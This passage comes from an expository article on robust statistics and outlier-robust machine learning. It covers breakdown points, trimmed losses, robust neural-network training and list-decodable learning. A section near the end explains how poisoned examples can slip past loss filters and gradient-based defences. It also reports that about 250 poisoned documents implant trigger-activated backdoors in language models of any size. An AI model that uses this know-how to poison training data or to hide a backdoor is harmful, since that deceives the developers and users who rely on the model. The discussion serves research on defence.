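Tyler quotes the general formula, which Huber derived in 1984. Let a be the average loss of the clean data at their best fit, as a share of the largest possible loss. The jump then comes at ε = (1 − a)/(2 − a). In the example, a is 1/9. Lower thresholds raise a and bring the jump forward:

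| Threshold T, in standard deviations of the noise | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε at which the fit jumps | 21% | 33% | 43% | 47% | 49% |

With a low threshold, many clean values count as outliers, so fitting a tight cluster of outliers gives a lower loss than fitting the clean data. Tyler simulated a dataset with 80% of the points drawn from a standard normal distribution and 20% packed closely around 5. With a narrow window, the main peak of the smoothed histogram was at the cluster near 5.

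A very high threshold can let outliers shift the fit. If 20% of the points are at 4, a threshold of 3 excludes them, but a threshold of 5 gives them full weight and shifts the fit by 0.8. Tyler therefore argues that, among losses of this kind, an estimator with a higher breakdown point is not always better.

The median fails more gradually than the truncated square. With distant outliers on one side, the median is off by 0.97 standard deviations at ε = 40%, where the truncated square has no error, and by about 1.8 at 48%, where the truncated square has already jumped to the outliers. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, prove more generally that when one-sided outliers make up a fixed share below one half, the median and the Huber fit stay bounded but do not converge to the true value. Tukey's biweight does converge if the outliers are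 far enough away and the clean share is above a limit. The same formula gives a limit of 9/17 for the truncated square with T = 3.

The threshold also depends on an estimate of the noise. If T is set to three times the estimated standard deviation, but that estimate is six times too small, the effective threshold is T = 0.5 and the jump comes at 21%. Klooster and Nielsen show that the usual robust estimates tend to be too large instead. For example, with 40% distant outliers on one side, the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median, rescaled) comes out at about 2.9 times the true noise level. The resulting threshold protects the fit from a distant cluster, but gives full weight to outliers up to about eight standard deviations away.

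Some losses avoid the early jump because they never level off. The Cauchy loss, log(1 + r²), keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If the outliers are at a large distance D from the clean centre, the average loss is about ε · log D² for a fit at the clean centre and about (1 − ε) · log D² for a fit at the outliers, so the best fit is at the larger group. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), which studies Bayesian versions of these estimators, recovers Huber's result that the breakdown point in this case is one half.

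### Large errors below the breakdown point

A robust estimate can have an unacceptably large error even when the fraction of outliers is well below the breakdown point. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) therefore counts how many observations must move to shift an estimate by at least a chosen amount. The median has an ordinary breakdown point of 50%, but in a large normal sample, moving 19% of the values is enough to shift it by half a standard deviation, and moving 34% shifts it by a full one.

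With many parameters, the error can be large even when the outlier fraction ε is small. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can both have an error of order ε√d in d dimensions, for example when all the outliers lie in a suitable common direction. At ε = 10% and d = 10,000, that is around ten standard deviations, ignoring constant factors. For normal data, the best possible error is of order ε in any dimension.

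### How a bad start makes outliers look clean

Selecting low-loss examples works only while outliers have higher loss than clean examples. Suppose that 70% of the values are 0, 30% are 10, and min-k-loss SGD fits a constant to them, using the lowest-loss example from k random draws at each step. When the fit is near 10, a step uses an outlier unless all k draws are clean, so the fit drifts toward 10 · (1 − 0.7^k). If that value is above 5, the fit stays closer to the outliers than to the clean values.

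| k | Average resting point, starting from 10 | Average resting point, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain SGD) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 0.02 |

A larger k improves the result from a good start and worsens it from a bad one.

Shah and colleagues set a limit of 1/(1 + κ^(3/2)) on the chance of picking an outlier. All the losses here have the same curvature, so κ is 1 and the limit is one half. At ε = 20%, the worst-case chance is 49% for k = 3 and 59% for k = 4, so escape from any starting point is guaranteed only for k up to 3.

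The exponent 3/2 combines two effects. One factor of κ arises because an outlier with high curvature can pull the fit κ times as hard as a clean example with low curvature at the same distance. The remaining factor of √κ arises because the fit has to get closer to the truth before a clean example with high curvature has a lower loss than an outlier with low curvature.

This makes the condition very strict. For a slope model y = wx with inputs from 1 to 10, κ is 100 and the limit is 0.1%. In several dimensions, one outlier much further away than the rest can also violate the condition, so Shah and colleagues suggest an initial filtering step.

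Small draws can also consist entirely of outliers, regardless of the starting point. With k = 10 and ε = 40%, this happens in about one draw in 9,500, and Haddock and colleagues note that every quantile then selects an outlier. Without a limit on gradient size, one such step can do arbitrarily large damage.

### When the model is flexible enough to fit the outliers

A large network can fit both the clean examples and the outliers, which leaves a robust loss with no large residuals to reject. Okuno and Yagishita (2023), in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, show this on 100 points in a square. The targets follow a known function of the two inputs plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, except for three that are replaced by values near 5, far above the rest. The networks have three hidden layers of 100 units, or about 20,600 parameters. The table gives the mean squared error on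 fresh points, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Checkered waves | Diagonal stripes | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, Huber loss | 0.124 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| Network, Huber loss | 0.634 | 0.488 | 0.043 |
| Network, Tukey's biweight | 0.458 | 0.304 | 0.017 |
| Network, repeatedly excluding high-loss examples | 0.160 | 0.527 | 0.011 |
| Network, trimmed loss and variation penalty | 0.061 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

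On the checkered function, both networks trained with a standard robust loss did worse than a linear model, which cannot represent the pattern. Their errors also varied widely between runs, and with Tukey's biweight the standard deviation was 0.655, larger than the mean error.

The usual breakdown point misses this failure because it only asks whether the parameters become infinite. An ordinary penalty on the weights keeps them finite, but the fitted function can still have a sharp peak at each outlier. Okuno and Yagishita therefore define a functional breakdown point, the smallest share of outliers that can make the function's variation infinite. Variation here means the size of the function's derivatives, added up over the whole input region:

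C(f) = weighted sum of ∫ |k-th derivatives of f(x)|^q dx

Their training objective is

½ · (1/n) · (sum of the h smallest squared residuals) + λ · C(f)

They prove that the variation stays finite as long as there are at most n − h outliers. A function that is zero everywhere has no variation, and its h smallest squared residuals add up to no more than the sum of the clean points' squared targets, however extreme the outliers are. The fitted function has an objective at least as low, so λ times its variation cannot exceed that sum.

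In a further test on the checkered function, the error was 0.064 with both parts of the objective, 0.187 with the trimmed loss alone and 0.356 with the variation penalty alone. The trimmed loss discarded ten points, more than enough for the three outliers. But a network that passes through all 100 points has a trimmed loss of zero whichever ten are discarded, so the loss doesn't penalize peaks at the outliers. The variation penalty alone smooths out the peaks, but the outliers still distort the fit around them.

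The method also helped on small real datasets with 5% of the training targets shifted by two standard deviations. On car fuel consumption, its error was 0.21 to 0.23, depending on the settings, compared with 0.75 to 1.13 for the other robustly trained networks. On liver disorders, a network that excluded high-loss examples did better, with an error of 1.15 compared with the method's 1.55 to 1.63.

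The evidence covers only low outlier fractions, and the real datasets have only three to five input variables. The algorithm estimates the penalty at random points in the input region, which would cover very little of the space of possible images. Like any breakdown result, the theorem guarantees only that the variation is finite, and the bound grows as λ shrinks.

Okuno and Yagishita chose settings without clean data by computing a trimmed loss on held-out data that also contained outliers. This loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the error on clean test data.

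### Guessing the outlier fraction wrong

Suppose that a trimmed loss keeps a share α of the examples and that all the outliers sit at one distant point. The exact minimum resists them only up to

ε = min(α, 1 − α)

If α, the fraction of points kept, is too high, the fit has to include some outliers. With 20% of the values at 100, the rest at 0 and α = 90%, half of the outliers remain in the fit, and the best constant is about 11. Moving the outliers to 1,000 raises it to about 111. If α is below one half, a minority of outliers can make up all the points kept. With α = 30% and 35% of the values at one outlying point, a fit at that point has zero loss.

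Keeping half of the data gives the most protection. When the fraction kept, α, is above one half, overestimating the outlier fraction ε makes the estimate less precise, while underestimating it leaves the error unbounded. But discarding too much data can seriously worsen the fit to examples that are correct but rare.

### Losing rare but correct examples

A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the example is unusual. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) discusses a dataset of bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. A network can learn to classify the background instead of the bird. The few waterbirds on land then have a high loss, even though their labels are correct.

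Consider 1,000 pictures, of which 100 have wrong labels and 40 are correctly labeled but rare, and suppose the network fits both kinds equally badly. Discarding the worst-fitted 10% matches the true outlier fraction ε, yet on average it removes 29 of the 40 rare pictures and keeps 29 of the 100 wrong labels. Average test accuracy may hardly change, because only 4% of the pictures are rare, but accuracy on the worst-performing group shows the damage.

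Many methods designed to help rare groups give high-loss examples more weight, which also gives more weight to wrong labels. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) derives weights of this kind. For fixed losses, and leaving out one further term, an example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/β). At β = 1, an example with a loss of 4 gets about 49 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. A penalty keeps the weights from concentrating too much. In tests with corrupted training data, the method gave corrupted examples less excess weight than simpler rules that emphasise a fixed share of the highest losses.

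Jo and colleagues weight training examples by how well they match a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, rather than by their loss. They first give the rare groups more weight in the validation set. They then use optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one collection of points into another with the least total movement, to compare each training example with validation examples of the same class, and give poorly matched examples less weight. They report better accuracy on the worst group than earlier methods, even when the wrong labels are concentrated in the rare groups. However, the method needs a validation set with correct labels and known groups, which most robust losses in this field do not.

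### Poisoned examples with a low loss

An adversary who knows about the filter can choose outliers that pass it. With the truncated square loss and a threshold of T = 3, an outlier at 1,000 has no influence. But if 10% of the values are at 2.9, just inside the threshold, the fit shifts by about 0.30. The median, which minimizes absolute error, shifts by 0.14, so a loss that rejects extreme points can do worse than absolute error when the outliers are moderate.

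Poisoned examples can also teach a model something that the clean examples never contradict. Take a model that predicts wx + vt, where t is 1 if the input contains some rare feature and 0 otherwise. If t is 1 only in the poisoned examples, these alone determine v. Adding more clean examples would not change the best v, whether the loss is squared, absolute or Huber. Once the model has learned v, it fits the poisoned examples well, so a loss filter would keep them. Their gradients are also close to zero, so SEVER would miss them too. Learning v does not change the loss on clean examples, because none of them has the feature.

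Large language models show a related effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The documents were designed to implant a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model.

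The number of poisoned documents stayed the same while the dataset grew, so ε fell more than twentyfold, but the attack did not weaken. For this kind of corruption, ε is a poor measure of the danger, and a guarantee that the average clean loss changes little at small ε offers no protection. The experiments don't show whether a loss filter would have removed the poisoned documents. The two-parameter model suggests that a filter would have to remove them before training fits them.

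### What remains possible beyond one half

When most of the data are outliers that may agree with one another, a method can still return several candidate answers. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies two versions of this problem. In list-decodable learning, the method returns a short list that must contain a good answer. In semi-verified learning, it also receives a few examples known to be clean.

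Suppose that 30% of the values lie near 0, 35% near 10 and 35% near 20, and that at least 30% are clean. Any of the three groups could be the clean one, so an estimator should return the list 0, 10 and 20. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) explains that a list is unavoidable in general because a majority of outliers can mimic legitimate data. The list can be short because each distant candidate needs its own share of the data, and at most three separate groups can each hold 30% of it. A single trusted value of 0.4 would be enough to pick the group near 0.

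Real groups overlap, and this makes accurate answers much harder. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study the mean of normal data with variance 1 in every direction. For an error of at most δ, they prove that the list needs about

exp(C · log²(1/(1 − ε)) / δ²)

candidates, where C is a constant, and that no method can do better apart from the value of C. The number doesn't depend on the dimension. At ε = 75%, setting C to 1 for illustration, it is 7 for δ = 1, about 2,200 for δ = 0.5 and about 20 trillion for δ = 0.25.

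Choosing from the list takes far fewer trusted examples than estimating the mean from trusted examples alone. With L candidates, it takes on the order of log(L)/δ² trusted examples. For L = 2,200 and δ = 0.5, that is about 31, ignoring constants, while averaging trusted examples in 10,000 dimensions would take 40,000. However, the guarantee for the efficient algorithm also requires at least exp(L) untrusted examples, which is impossible for a list this long. A few trusted examples can therefore make up for an outlier majority in principle, but this isn't yet a practical way to train a model.
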